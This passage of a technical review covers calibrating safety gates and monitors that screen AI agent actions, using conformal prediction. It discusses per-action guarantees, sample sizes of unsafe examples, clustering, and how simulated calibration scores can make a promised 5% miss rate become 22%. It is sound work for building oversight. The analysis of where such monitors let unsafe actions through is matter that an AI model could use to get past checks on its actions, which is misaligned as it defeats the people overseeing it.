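In *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026) seek a guarantee for each action the system can take. Among the cases in which it takes that action, the prediction set must contain the true label at least 1 − α of the time.

The system chooses by comparing worst cases. For each available decision, it finds the worst outcome among the labels still in the prediction set, and takes the decision whose worst outcome is best. A developer might give a gate these values:

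| Decision | If the action is safe | If the action is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | 10 | −100 |
| Block | −20 | 10 |
| Review | 5 | 5 |

The best choice is to allow the action if only "safe" remains and to block it if only "unsafe" remains. If both remain, the worst outcomes of allowing, blocking and reviewing are −100, −20 and 5, so the gate chooses review. With these values, the method follows the three-way rule. The new guarantee is then that at most a share α of allowed actions are unsafe and at most a share α of blocked actions are safe.

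Coverage among cases that receive the same decision is harder to achieve than coverage within known groups because the decisions depend on the prediction sets. Changing a threshold changes which cases the gate allows, and so changes the group in which coverage has to hold. Zhu and colleagues give each decision its own threshold. For each possible label of a new case, they add the case with that label to the calibration data and fit all the thresholds together. They keep the label if it belongs to the resulting prediction set. Like full conformal prediction, this treats the new case in the same way as the calibration cases, but it requires a new optimization for every possible label of every new case.

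The guarantee assumes exchangeable data, a finite list of decisions and values fixed in advance. As with the router, prevalence must be the same in the data as in deployment.

A single α for all decisions works poorly for a safety gate. If 2% of actions are unsafe, a 5% limit on unsafe actions among those allowed is useless, because a gate that allowed everything would meet it. But a 5% limit on safe actions among those blocked is very strict. A gate that blocked 100 unsafe actions could block only five safe ones, so it would have to send most suspicious actions for review.

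Zhu and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays with four possible diagnoses and four possible decisions, using α = 0.05. It was the only method to reach the coverage target for every decision, and it made fewer critical errors, which are decisions that are very harmful given the patient's actual condition. It chose quarantine for 2.7% of patients, while the competing methods never did. Its prediction sets contained an average of 3.37 of the four diagnoses, compared with 3.25 for the strongest competitor. Sets that large rule out very little, so both methods were choosing decisions that would be tolerable under almost any diagnosis. In a second test, on whether to recommend a film, the method also met its target for both decisions and reduced critical errors.

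### Passport photographs

Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova (2026), in *Class-Conditional Conformal Triage for ICAO Face-Image Compliance under Class Imbalance*, applied the three-way rule to passport photographs, which must meet international requirements such as open eyes, a neutral expression and a uniform background. An existing program, BioGaze, returns pass or fail for each requirement. The researchers wanted a system that could also ask for a new photograph, which corresponds to review in the three-way rule.

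For each of the 14 criteria they tested, they trained a logistic regression classifier on BioGaze's 14 verdicts and seven other measurements, such as head angle. They then calibrated its scores with α = 0.1, once with a single threshold and once with separate thresholds for compliant and violating images. The images came from TONO, a synthetic dataset of 275 invented people. Each random split assigned 165 people to training, 55 to calibration and 55 to testing, so no face appeared in more than one part.

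With a single threshold, overall coverage was about 90%, as intended. But violations were much rarer than compliant images for each criterion, and average coverage among violations over ten splits was below 90% for 11 of the 14 criteria. It was lowest, at 37%, for posterization, an effect that reduces smooth shading to flat patches of colour. With separate thresholds, average coverage among violations was between 89% and 92% for every criterion. Coverage still varied widely between splits, ranging from 60% to 100% for frontal pose, which typically had only about 12 violations for calibration.

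The effect on decisions was much smaller than the effect on coverage. The next table gives averages over the 14 criteria and five splits.

| Method | False alarms | Violations rejected | Violations accepted | Retakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioGaze alone | 14.5% | 95.5% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Classifier alone | 4.8% | 93.7% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Chow's rule | 2.7% | 80.0% | 3.9% | 9.6% |
| Two tuned thresholds | 1.5% | 79.8% | 4.8% | 7.3% |
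| Conformal, one threshold | 3.5% | 80.8% | 4.9% | 7.4% |
| Conformal, separate thresholds | 3.9% | 87.8% | 3.9% | 10.4% |
| Randomized adaptive sets | 2.6% | 89.0% | 3.8% | 7.2% |

Chow's rule triggers a retake when the classifier's confidence in its most probable label is below a tuned threshold. The two-threshold method tunes each end of the retake band separately, weighting an accepted violation ten times as heavily as a false alarm. Another conformal method, adaptive prediction sets, adds labels in order of probability. It did well here but has no guarantee for each class.

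Both tuned rules produced fewer false alarms and slightly fewer retake requests than the separate conformal thresholds, but they rejected fewer violations outright. Most of the improvement over BioGaze came from the classifier, before any conformal calibration.

With a single threshold, the prediction sets omitted the true label for about 18% of violations in these five splits, but the system accepted only 4.9% of violations. The other 13% or so had empty sets, which led to retakes. Separate thresholds reduced the omissions to about 10% of violations, including the 3.9% that the system accepted. Here too, empty sets were more common than sets with both labels (6% of all sets against 4%). As Sadinle and colleagues would predict, an α of 0.1 was loose for many of these classifiers.

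The advantage of separate thresholds is that they limit the miss rate in advance. Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova recommend them when an authority needs a documented, auditable limit, and estimate that they add one to three percentage points of false alarms. They recommend a tuned rule for an operator who only wants the best measured performance within a fixed retake budget. Choosing α cannot enforce such a budget, because retakes stayed at about 10% or more at every value they tried.

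The classifier's accuracy probably depends on how the collection was made. Every image in the analysis violates exactly one criterion, so a failed check on one criterion is strong evidence that the image meets the others. When the researchers removed the verdicts for other criteria, the reduction in false alarms compared with BioGaze fell from 67% to 26%. With only the seven measurements, false alarms rose to 40%. Coverage among violations stayed at 90% or more throughout, but with the weakest inputs 55% of the prediction sets contained both labels.

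The researchers also combined the 14 results into one decision per photograph, rejecting it if any criterion showed a clear violation and accepting it only if all 14 were clearly compliant. In the first split, the system rejected 942 of 994 test images, asked for 52 retakes and accepted none. Of the 925 images with a violation, it rejected 57 for the wrong reason. The other 69 met all 14 criteria, but the head was too large, a fault BioGaze does not check. The system rejected 68 of these and asked for one retake. The researchers acknowledge that, because the system accepted no images, the test provides no evidence that its acceptances are safe.

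The paper acknowledges that its guarantee assumes exchangeable images, while each person contributes about 14 or 15 related ones. Its checks found at most a mild effect, though they could have missed a small one. The paper does not test the method on real photographs or on images with several violations, and it proposes a collection of 58,633 images of 1,016 people as the next step. A later section covers the separate problem of whether limits calibrated on synthetic images hold for real ones.

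### Several gates at once

Each limit in the passport study applies to one criterion. If 14 prediction sets each contain the true label 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all 14 are right 23% of the time (0.9^14), and Yildirim and Skarga-Bandurova measured 27%.

The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To get 90% joint coverage over 14 criteria, each one may have an error rate of only 0.1/14, or about 0.7%. A finite threshold then requires at least 139 violations per criterion for calibration. The criterion with the most had between 93 and 143, depending on the split, so the separate thresholds were almost always infinite and every photograph needed a retake. A single threshold for both classes could draw on about 820 calibration images and stayed finite. It reached 91% joint coverage, but 96% of photographs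 needed a retake. (Any unclear criterion led to a retake in this test, even if another showed a clear violation.)

However, a gate may not need joint coverage. The system accepts a photograph only if all 14 sets contain "compliant" alone. It can accept a photograph with closed eyes only if it makes an error on the open-eyes criterion, which happens with probability at most α. The other 13 checks can only lower the chance of acceptance, so the limit on accepted violations needs no correction for the number of criteria.

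The same argument applies when an agent has several gates. *MAS-Guard* (2026) combines its guardrails by taking the most restrictive verdict. From strictest to mildest, the verdicts are to block an action, ask the user to confirm it, give the agent feedback so it can correct itself, or allow it. If developers calibrated one gate on attempts to leak data and another on attempts to delete backups, the combined system would allow at most a share α of each kind. No such limit would apply to a kind of unsafe action that no gate was calibrated on.

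False alarms accumulate under this rule. If each of 14 gates stopped 5% of safe actions independently of the others, together they would stop 51%. The worst case is 70%, when no two gates stop the same safe action.

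## How many real examples each class needs

A limit on the miss rate requires examples of unsafe actions, and a lower limit requires more of them.

### The minimum for a useful threshold

Suppose a developer has n unsafe calibration actions. The strictest gate that still uses the ranks allows an action only if its risk score is lower than all n of theirs. By the rank argument, its miss rate is 1/(n + 1). For this to be at most α,

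n ≥ 1/α − 1.

This gives the earlier minimums of 19 unsafe examples for a 5% limit and 99 for 1%. A 10% limit requires nine, and 0.1% requires 999. If 2% of actions are unsafe, a developer who labels actions at random has to label about 950 to find 19 unsafe ones. If one action in 1,000 is unsafe, the developer has to label about 19,000.

A few examples above the minimum can make the gate stop more safe actions. With a 5% limit, the threshold is the lowest unsafe score when there are 19 to 38 unsafe examples, and it moves to the second lowest at 39. Between 19 and 38, each added example can lower the lowest score but not raise it, so the gate becomes stricter than the limit requires. For the bell-curve scores from earlier, with the two classes' averages three standard deviations apart, the gate stops on average 15% of safe actions with 19 unsafe examples, 22% with 38 and 12% with 39. With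 unlimited examples it would stop 9%.

### Below the minimum

A developer with too few examples can still meet the limit by stopping some actions at random. With nine unsafe examples, a gate that allows only actions scoring below all nine has a miss rate of 10%. If it also stops a random half of all actions, the miss rate falls to 5%, but the false-alarm rate is at least 50%.

Luo and colleagues prove that no rule of this kind can do much better. With n unsafe examples and a limit of α on the miss rate, the false-alarm rate is at least

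1 − (n + 1)α.

With nine examples, the bound is 50% at a 5% limit and 90% at a 1% limit. Once n reaches 1/α − 1, the bound is zero and has no effect.

The proof covers rules that use a new action's score only through its rank among the unsafe examples, and that may also stop a fixed share of actions at random. Let γ (gamma) be the share of actions for which the rule uses the rank. Unless the rule stops every action, it allows actions with at least one rank. An unsafe action has that rank with probability 1/(n + 1), so the miss rate is at least γ/(n + 1). The rule stops the remaining 1 − γ of actions whether or not they are safe, so the false-alarm rate is at least 1 − γ. Combining the two inequalities gives the bound.

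Luo and colleagues conjecture that the bound holds for all rules, including those that use the actual values of the scores. A cruder argument gives a weaker bound for every rule. Suppose the detector cannot distinguish a tenth of unsafe actions from safe ones. The chance that nine random examples include none of these is 0.9^9, or 39%, and the developer then has no sign that they exist. In that case, the rule will allow them as often as it allows safe actions, so its miss rate is at least 0.1 × 39%, or 3.9%, multiplied by the share of safe actions it allows. To keep the miss rate below 1%, it can allow at most about 26% of safe actions.

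Both arguments concern limits that hold for any distribution of scores. A developer who assumes a particular distribution can set a threshold from a few examples, but the limit then depends on that assumption being accurate.

### How the true miss rate varies

Even with enough examples, the limit holds only on average over possible calibration sets, and the developer draws just one. Ramos and colleagues describe exactly how the result varies from one calibration set to another when scores are independent draws from one continuous distribution.

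To see where their formula comes from, convert each risk score to its percentile among all unsafe actions. If the threshold falls at the third percentile, the gate's true miss rate is 3%. The percentiles of n randomly drawn unsafe actions are simply n random numbers between 0 and 1. If the threshold is the k-th smallest unsafe score, the true miss rate is therefore the k-th smallest of n such numbers, which follows a known distribution:

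true miss rate ~ Beta(k, n + 1 − k).

The miss rate averages k/(n + 1), the usual conformal guarantee. Tied scores can only make high miss rates less likely, because the gate stops every action whose score equals the threshold.

When the threshold is the lowest score among the n examples, the true miss rate exceeds 5% exactly when none of the examples came from the lowest-scoring 5% of unsafe actions. This has probability 0.95^n. With 19 examples, the fewest that allow a 5% limit, a developer has a 38% chance of deploying a gate that misses more than 5% of unsafe actions.

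The table shows how the risk changes with more examples. The first four rows use the ordinary conformal threshold for a 5% limit.

| Unsafe examples | Threshold | Average miss rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% | Chance that it exceeds 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | lowest score | 5% | 38% | 14% |
| 39 | second lowest | 5% | 41% | 9% |
| 99 | fifth lowest | 5% | 44% | 3% |
| 999 | 50th lowest | 5% | 48% | almost 0% |
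| 59 | lowest score | 1.7% | 5% | 0.2% |

The ordinary threshold is set so that the miss rate averages exactly 5%. With more examples, the chance that the true rate is above the 5% limit rises towards one half, but the excess tends to be smaller. With 999 examples, the true rate will almost certainly be close to 5%, while with 19 it could easily be 10%.

When more classes have their own thresholds, it is more likely that at least one class will fall well short of its coverage target. Ding and colleagues calculate that a class with ten calibration examples and a 90% coverage target has a 10.7% chance of coverage below 80%. If a developer calibrated 20 kinds of unsafe action this way, about two of them would probably have miss rates above 20%, and the developer couldn't tell which from the calibration data.

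### Limits with a stated confidence

A developer can instead ask for a threshold that is very likely to meet the limit:

P(true miss rate ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ.

As with the router in the previous section, δ (delta) is the accepted chance of drawing a bad calibration set. In the last row of the table, the developer uses the lowest score among 59 unsafe examples as the threshold and can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is at most 5%.

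Luo and colleagues argue that such limits require far more data than the average kind, on the order of 1/α² unsafe examples instead of 1/α. They ask how many examples would show that a fixed warning system meets its limit, and answer with Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an observed average can stray from the true one. Even if the system misses none of its n test cases, the inequality requires

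n ≥ ln(1/δ) / (2α²).

To show with 95% confidence that a system's miss rate is at most 5%, Hoeffding's inequality requires 600 examples with no misses, but the exact calculation requires only 59. A system whose miss rate is above the limit α catches all n cases with probability less than (1 − α)^n. This bound falls to δ, the allowed chance of error, when n is about ln(1/δ)/α.

Hoeffding's inequality is so much looser because it uses the same margin of error for every miss rate, although the observed rate varies much less between samples when the true rate is low. With 59 examples, the observed rate has a standard deviation of 6.5 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, but only 2.8 points if it is 5%. Luo and colleagues describe the inequality as the tightest possible up to constants, which is true for rates near 50% but not for the low rates that a safety gate needs.

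The next table gives the smallest number of unsafe examples for each kind of limit.

| Limit on the miss rate | On average | With 90% confidence | With 95% confidence | With 99% confidence | With 95% confidence, by Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 22 | 29 | 44 | 150 |
| 5% | 19 | 45 | 59 | 90 | 600 |
| 1% | 99 | 230 | 299 | 459 | 14,979 |

So guaranteeing a miss-rate limit with 95% confidence takes about three times as many examples as guaranteeing it on average, whatever the limit. Luo and colleagues are still right that 30 examples are too few to guarantee a 5% limit with 95% confidence, because a system with a 5% miss rate would catch all 30 about 21% of the time.

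The numbers in the table are minimums, and a gate that only just meets them stops many safe actions. With 59 unsafe examples, a 5% limit on average lets the developer set the threshold at the third-lowest score, while 95% confidence in that limit requires the lowest. For the bell-curve scores used above, the average false-alarm rate is 11% with the third-lowest score and 26% with the lowest. Using the second-lowest score with 95% confidence requires 93 unsafe examples.

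In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) propose making this kind of limit standard when data are scarce. They study models that replace slow engineering simulations, for example of the air pressure on an aircraft's surface, where some regions have few data points. With 100 calibration cases and a 90% coverage target, they find that nearly half of ordinary conformal predictors have a true coverage below 90%, and around one in ten below 86%.

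Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues use the Beta distribution to find the least strict threshold that still gives the required confidence. For a gate with 100 unsafe examples, a 10% limit and 95% confidence, their method would choose the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth-lowest. The two thresholds converge slowly as the calibration set grows. With 1,000 unsafe examples and a 5% limit, the method would use the 39th-lowest score instead of the 50th. Ramos and colleagues trace this use of the Beta distribution to Vovk's 2012 paper. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues mainly contribute a practical procedure, with open-source software to carry it out.

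The same calculation also gives the limit that an existing set of examples can support. A developer with 12 unsafe actions can guarantee a miss rate of at most 7.7% on average, or at most 22% with 95% confidence. Anthropic measured auto mode's misses on 52 real dangerous actions, and a set of that size would lower those limits to 1.9% and 5.6%.

The right kind of limit depends on how often the developer calibrates. A company that sets a new threshold for each of its thousand customers, using fresh examples each time, can expect good and bad draws to balance out, so the average is informative. If a developer calibrates once and deploys the gate everywhere, a bad draw affects every user until the next calibration, so a limit with a stated confidence seems worth the extra examples. The standard calculation for that limit requires independent draws, which is a stronger assumption than the exchangeability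 required for the average limit.

### Clustering similar classes

A developer who cannot find enough examples of one class can borrow from others. Ding and colleagues introduced clustered conformal prediction in 2023 for image classifiers with hundreds of classes and few calibration examples of each. It works as follows:

1. Randomly split the calibration set into two parts.
2. In the first part, summarize each class by several points of its score distribution, such as the scores that 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of its examples fall below.
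3. Group the classes with similar summaries, giving more weight to classes with more examples. Put classes with too few examples to summarize into a separate group.
4. In the second part, compute one threshold per cluster from all the examples of its classes. For the separate group, use a single threshold computed from every class.

Ding and colleagues tested the method with a 90% coverage target. The table shows their results on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, using one minus the model's probability as the nonconformity score. The coverage gap is the average absolute difference between a class's coverage and 90%, in percentage points.

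| Average examples per class | Method | Coverage gap | Labels per prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | one threshold | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 10 | separate thresholds | 7.7 | 354.4 |
| 10 | clustered | 4.9 | 2.5 |
| 20 | one threshold | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 20 | separate thresholds | 5.4 | 23.0 |
| 20 | clustered | 3.9 | 2.7 |
| 75 | one threshold | 5.2 | 1.9 |
| 75 | separate thresholds | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| 75 | clustered | 2.8 | 2.7 |

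With ten examples per class on average, many classes have fewer than nine, so their separate thresholds are infinite and every prediction set contains those classes. Clustering avoids this and comes closest to the target when data are limited but not extremely scarce. Ding and colleagues recommend a single threshold when most classes have fewer than about ten examples, clustering from about 20 to 75, and separate thresholds when even the rarest class has about 100. They caution that these boundaries depend on the data and the score.

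Clustering guarantees coverage for each cluster rather than for each class. If all the classes in a cluster had the same score distribution, the guarantee would also hold for each class. Ding and colleagues prove that if the distributions differ, coverage in each class is at least 1 − α − d, where d is the largest difference between any two classes in the cluster. The difference between two classes is measured at the score where the shares of their examples at or below that score are furthest apart. If no two classes in a cluster differ by more than three percentage points, a 90% target guarantees at least 87% coverage for each class. However, the developer can only estimate d, and has the least data for the rarest classes.

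Clustering doesn't help a gate with only two classes, safe and unsafe. It becomes relevant when the developer divides unsafe actions into kinds, but the method was designed for far more classes than a gate is likely to have. For eight kinds with 40 examples each, Ding and colleagues' formula for the number of clusters gives one, which amounts to a single threshold. The method also puts very rare classes in a group of their own. If the calibration set includes safe actions, that group's threshold comes mostly from them, which removes the protection that separate thresholds were meant to give. Computing the group's threshold from unsafe actions alone would be safer.

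Simple pooling also removes the guarantee for each kind and leaves only the α/p bound. This happened with the rare credential fields that Rahman and colleagues pooled with other roles.

*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* cites a 2025 clustering method by Gao and colleagues that aims to treat groups fairly while keeping prediction sets small. *Class Adaptive Conformal Training* (Marani, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) instead changes how the classifier is trained, penalizing large prediction sets and automatically increasing the penalty for classes whose sets remain too large. This gives rare classes smaller sets, but the paper's stated guarantee is marginal, so it does not ensure coverage for any one class.

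Separate thresholds can also work with fewer than 100 examples per class. In *Class-Conditional Conformal Prediction for Signal Temporal Logic Inference with Many Classes*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) classified recordings of a robot arm doing 12 tasks. They had an average of 38 calibration examples per task and a coverage target of 90%. With one threshold for all tasks, the lowest coverage on any task was 75%. Separate thresholds raised it to 87%, while the average prediction set grew only from 1.13 labels to 1.25. With so few examples per task, chance could easily produce the remaining shortfall.

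### Shrinking thresholds toward a shared value

Another way to borrow data is to compute a threshold for each group and then move it part of the way toward the threshold for everyone. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* tests this on its 12 groups of survey respondents. The combined threshold is

w × group threshold + (1 − w) × overall threshold, where w = n/(n + 50)

and n is the number of calibration cases in the group. The smallest group, with 32 cases, gets a weight of 0.39 on its own threshold, and the largest, with 355, gets 0.88.

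For the strongest predictor, the combined thresholds barely narrowed the average gap between the best- and worst-covered groups, from 13.5 percentage points with one threshold to 13.3. Their clearer benefit is stability. Separate thresholds enlarged one small group's prediction sets by 0.44 labels on average, while the largest increase with combined thresholds was 0.16.

Shrinkage gives up the finite-sample guarantee for each group, and the paper evaluates it empirically, without a theorem. For a gate, shrinking toward the pooled threshold could be dangerous. In the earlier example with 39 unsafe actions, the threshold for the label "unsafe" was 0.80 and the pooled threshold was 0.40. The formula would give 0.58, so the gate would stop actions with risk scores of about 0.42 or more instead of 0.20 or more. Most of the pooled calibration data come from safe actions, so shrinkage would replace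 evidence about unsafe actions with evidence about safe ones.

The formula also fails for groups with fewer than 1/α − 1 examples, which is where developers would most want it. Such a group's own threshold is infinite, so the weighted average that includes it is infinite too. This problem did not arise in the survey because the smallest group had 32 cases, and a 90% target requires only nine.

### Searching for real unsafe outputs

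A developer can also use the budget to find more failures. With a language model, this means generating many responses to each prompt and checking every one. But if one response in a million is unsafe, ten responses per prompt will almost never reveal a failure.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, estimate the time-to-unsafe-sampling, which is how many responses a model can give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. For each new prompt, the method gives a lower bound, such as 200 responses. For at least 90% of prompts, the first unsafe response is meant to come no earlier than the bound. Like the limits in the section on stated confidence, this coverage holds with a chosen probability over calibration sets.

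Many prompts produce no unsafe response before the budget runs out. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial ends while some patients are still alive, so Davidov and colleagues borrow methods from survival analysis. For each calibration prompt, a trained model first predicts the number of responses by which there is, say, a 20% chance that an unsafe one has appeared. Davidov and colleagues then either generate up to that many responses, subject to a cap, or skip the prompt entirely. If they stopped earlier without seeing an unsafe response, they couldn't tell whether the prediction was too high, and generating more responses than predicted would add nothing to the calculation.

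The researchers choose at random which prompts to keep, with probabilities set to make the result as stable as the budget allows. A prompt that needs four times as many responses as another is half as likely to be kept, unless the other is certain to be kept. To compensate, a kept prompt that had a one-in-four chance counts as four prompts. The researchers must fix the number of responses for each prompt before generating any, because extending the search when a prompt looks promising would bias the result.

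Large weights weaken the guarantee. Under the paper's formula, a maximum weight of ten would reduce the guaranteed share of prompts from 90% to about 75%, given about 20,000 calibration prompts and 90% confidence. The cap on responses per prompt limits the weights.

Davidov and colleagues tested the method on 99,442 prompts from a public collection for measuring toxic language, using Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model. The bounds held for close to 90% of test prompts at every budget they tried, while a simpler way of allocating the budget fell short when the budget was small. The experiment used about 30 million responses, most of them to train the predictor. A second model, Detoxify, classified the responses, so the results show when Detoxify first flags a response as toxic, which may differ from when a person would.

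This approach does not limit a gate's miss rate, because it bounds a different quantity. It could help a developer decide which prompts need stricter checks, but the 90% figure applies to all prompts together. Davidov and colleagues warn that it may not hold among prompts selected for having especially high or low bounds.

The unsafe responses found in such a search could also serve as calibration examples for a gate, though the paper does not try this. They would have to be exchangeable with the unsafe responses that the gate will receive. A search that keeps only the first failure for each prompt would break this condition, because it would give a prompt that fails often the same single example as one that fails rarely, even though the first prompt causes far more of the failures in actual use.

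Collecting examples from the gate's own alerts causes a more serious bias. All of those examples have high risk scores, since the gate would otherwise have allowed them. A threshold computed from them would be too high, and the gate would miss more unsafe actions than the limit permits. A developer who wants to keep the guarantee must also look for unsafe actions among those the gate allowed, where they are hardest to find.

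## What simulated scores do to the guarantee

Real unsafe actions are hard to find, so a developer may simulate some. The threshold formula works the same way on simulated scores as on real ones, because it uses only the number of scores and their order. But the rank argument also requires that the new action's score be equally likely to have any rank among the calibration scores. Whether simulation breaks this condition depends on what the developer simulates.

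### Where simulation enters

The simplest way to simulate scores is to draw them from an assumed distribution. A developer might fit a bell curve to 20 real unsafe scores and draw 1,000 numbers from it, without generating any actions or running the detector. The rank argument then fails, because a real score is exchangeable with these numbers only if the curve exactly matches the distribution of real scores.

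A developer can also reuse real scores. Suppose the developer has 20 and copies each one 50 times. For a 1% limit on misses, the threshold is the tenth-lowest of the 1,000 scores, which is the lowest real score. By the rank argument for the 20 real scores, the gate misses 1 in 21 unsafe actions on average, or 4.8%. The copies aren't exchangeable with the new score, because every copy has 49 duplicates in the list and the new score normally has none. Adding random noise to the copies removes the duplicates, but the developer has to decide how much to add, and that choice affects the lowest scores, which set the threshold.

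The real detector scores synthetic cases, such as attacks written by a language model, but these cases may differ from those the gate will screen, so exchangeability can still fail. They may not even belong to the right class. Bista and colleagues excluded one synthetic dataset from their phishing study because it turned out to be a test suite for protocol vulnerabilities, with malicious scripts instead of phishing emails.

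Another option is to collect real cases and have a model label them. The rank argument then applies to new actions that the model would label "unsafe", which may differ from the actions that are unsafe. Suppose the model labels a fifth of unsafe actions "safe", and the detector gives these its lowest scores. A gate that misses 5% of the labelled unsafe actions then misses 24% of all unsafe ones (20% plus 5% of the other 80%). It is plausible that both would miss the same actions when the labelling model and the detector are similar. If the model instead labels harmless actions "unsafe", this adds low scores to the list, which lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms.

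*Synthetic Counterfactual Labels for Efficient Conformal Counterfactual Inference* (2025) uses a predictive model, possibly a language model, to generate labels for the outcomes that untreated people would have had with treatment, since those outcomes cannot be observed. According to the paper, these labels only approximate the true outcomes, which makes coverage harder to guarantee.

Generated labels can also improve results for reasons unrelated to the information they carry about each case. *How Synthetic Labels Improve Conformal Prediction* (2026) compares them with a placebo that shuffles the same synthetic scores among the inputs. An important part of the improvement came from stabilizing the threshold, though the correctly matched scores added some information in the settings tested. The labelling model's accuracy alone did not predict how useful its labels were.

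The rank argument still holds when a simulator only helps to compute the score, because the calibration cases and their labels are real and the simulator's mistakes affect calibration cases and new cases alike. The driver-warning system from Luo and colleagues uses a simulator this way, as would a gate that ran each command in a disposable copy of the user's system and scored the result.

*How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) uses this design to predict whether a robot controlled by camera images will stay safe. A learned model forecasts the coming images, and an evaluator assesses the safety of what they show. Forecasting errors accumulate, so later images can look unlike the evaluator's training data. The evaluator therefore adapts to such images during use. The rank argument would then hold only if the developer applied the same adaptation procedure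 to the calibration cases, because otherwise the scorer would no longer be frozen.

### How a 5% limit becomes 22%

Let F(t) be the share of real unsafe actions that score below t, and G(t) the share of simulated ones. With many simulated scores, the developer's threshold is close to the point t where G(t) = α. The gate allows real unsafe actions that score below t, so

true miss rate = F(t), where G(t) = α.

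Alpha only determines the threshold. The true miss rate equals alpha only if the real and simulated distributions have the same share of scores below that threshold.

This example converts each risk score r to log-odds, ln(r/(1 − r)), so a score of 0.5 becomes 0. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, which makes a normal distribution a natural fit. Suppose the simulated unsafe scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, while the real ones have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The means correspond to risk scores of 0.88 and 0.82, close enough that the simulation may look reasonable.

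In a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations below the mean. The developer's threshold is therefore 2 − 1.645 = 0.355, which corresponds to a risk score of about 0.59. On the real distribution, this threshold is only (1.5 − 0.355)/1.5 = 0.763 standard deviations below the mean. 22% of real unsafe actions score below it, so the gate misses 22% of them instead of 5%.

Stricter limits reduce the miss rate but make the promise less accurate.

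| Promised miss rate | Threshold (log-odds) | True miss rate | True rate divided by promised rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.72 | 30% | 3 |
| 5% | 0.355 | 22% | 4.5 |
| 1% | −0.33 | 11% | 11 |
| 0.1% | −1.09 | 4.2% | 42 |

Adding a few real examples barely lowers the miss rate. With 20 real and 980 simulated scores, the threshold for a 5% limit is the 50th lowest of the 1,000. About 49 simulated scores and four or five real ones lie below the old threshold of 0.355, so the new threshold is only slightly lower, at about 0.32, and the miss rate is still about 22%. With equal numbers of real and simulated scores, the threshold falls to −0.48 and the miss rate to about 9%.

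A mixed calibration set limits the miss rate averaged over real and simulated actions. If the target miss rate is α, a share p of the examples is real, and the calibration set is large, the limit for real actions alone is α/p, as it is for a rare class under a single threshold. With a 5% target and equal numbers of real and simulated scores, real actions could therefore be missed up to 10% of the time. If only 2% of the scores are real, α/p is 250%, so the guarantee doesn't limit the miss rate on real actions.

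### When the simulation is too pessimistic

Now suppose the two distributions are swapped, so the simulated scores have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the real scores have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1. The threshold for a 5% limit is 1.5 − 1.645 × 1.5 = −0.967. This is almost three standard deviations below the real mean, so the gate misses only 0.15% of unsafe actions.

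The extra caution causes many false alarms. If safe actions have a mean score of −1 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold based on the real unsafe scores would stop about 9% of them, while the one based on simulated scores stops 49%. Among 9,800 safe actions, false alarms rise from about 860 to about 4,770.

An optimistic simulation can also be attractive. In the original example, a threshold based on the real scores would stop 49% of safe actions, while the simulated threshold stops only 9%. A developer who measured false alarms on real safe actions would see a large improvement and might credit the larger calibration set, even though the gate had only become more lenient.

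*Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) points out that, without further assumptions, nobody can know in advance whether a difference between calibration data and new data will make coverage too low or too high.

### A bound on the error

The same paper bounds how much a difference of this kind can reduce coverage. The bound uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between two distributions' probabilities for the same event. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. In the example, it is about 0.24.

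Suppose that s of the n unsafe calibration scores are simulated, the rest are real, and all are independent. Let d be the distance between the real and simulated score distributions. The result from Barber and colleagues then gives

miss rate ≤ α + s/(n + 1) × (2d − d²).

The proof swaps the new score with a calibration score. If the calibration score is real, the swap doesn't change the distribution of the data, so real scores add nothing to the bound. If it is simulated, the swap changes the distribution at both positions, so the bound contains 2d − d² instead of d.

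For a 5% limit, the bound on the miss rate is 46% with 980 simulated scores and 20 real ones, and 26% with equal numbers of each. The true miss rates, 22% and 9%, are well below the bounds because each bound has to hold for any two distributions that far apart.

When all the calibration scores are independent draws from one distribution, a simpler bound applies, and the miss rate is at most α + d, or 29% in the example. Bista and colleagues give this form of the bound for false alarms, where d is the distance between the calibration mail and new legitimate mail.

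The guarantee depends on the distance between the simulated and real scores, which can be much smaller than the distance between the inputs. Unusual formatting might make synthetic emails easy to recognize, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee if it has no effect on the detector's scores.

Giving simulated scores less weight also reduces the possible loss. Angelopoulos and colleagues present a version of the bound in which each calibration score has a fixed weight and scores with little weight add little to the error. If the simulated scores have no weight, only the real examples count, and the developer again has too few of them.

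### Why a few real cases cannot measure the distance

To use these bounds, a developer needs to know d, but a small real sample gives a very poor estimate of it. Suppose the developer divides the scale into ten bins, each containing a tenth of the simulated scores, and counts how many of 20 real scores fall into each. Even if the two distributions were identical, chance differences in the counts would produce an average estimated distance of 0.26, which is more than the true distance of 0.24 in the example. Fewer bins would reduce the noise but hide differences within each bin.

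The difficulty is greatest in the lower tail, which contains the threshold and very few real scores. Suppose the simulation is accurate except that 5% of real unsafe actions get very low scores that it never produces. The distance between the simulated and real score distributions is only 0.05, but the actual miss rate is about 6% instead of the intended 1%. A sample of 20 real unsafe actions has a 36% chance of including none of the low-scoring ones.

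The developer could test the threshold directly on real unsafe actions, without using the distance. But showing with 95% confidence that the threshold misses at most 5% of them takes at least 59 real examples, which would be enough to set a threshold with the same guarantee without simulation.

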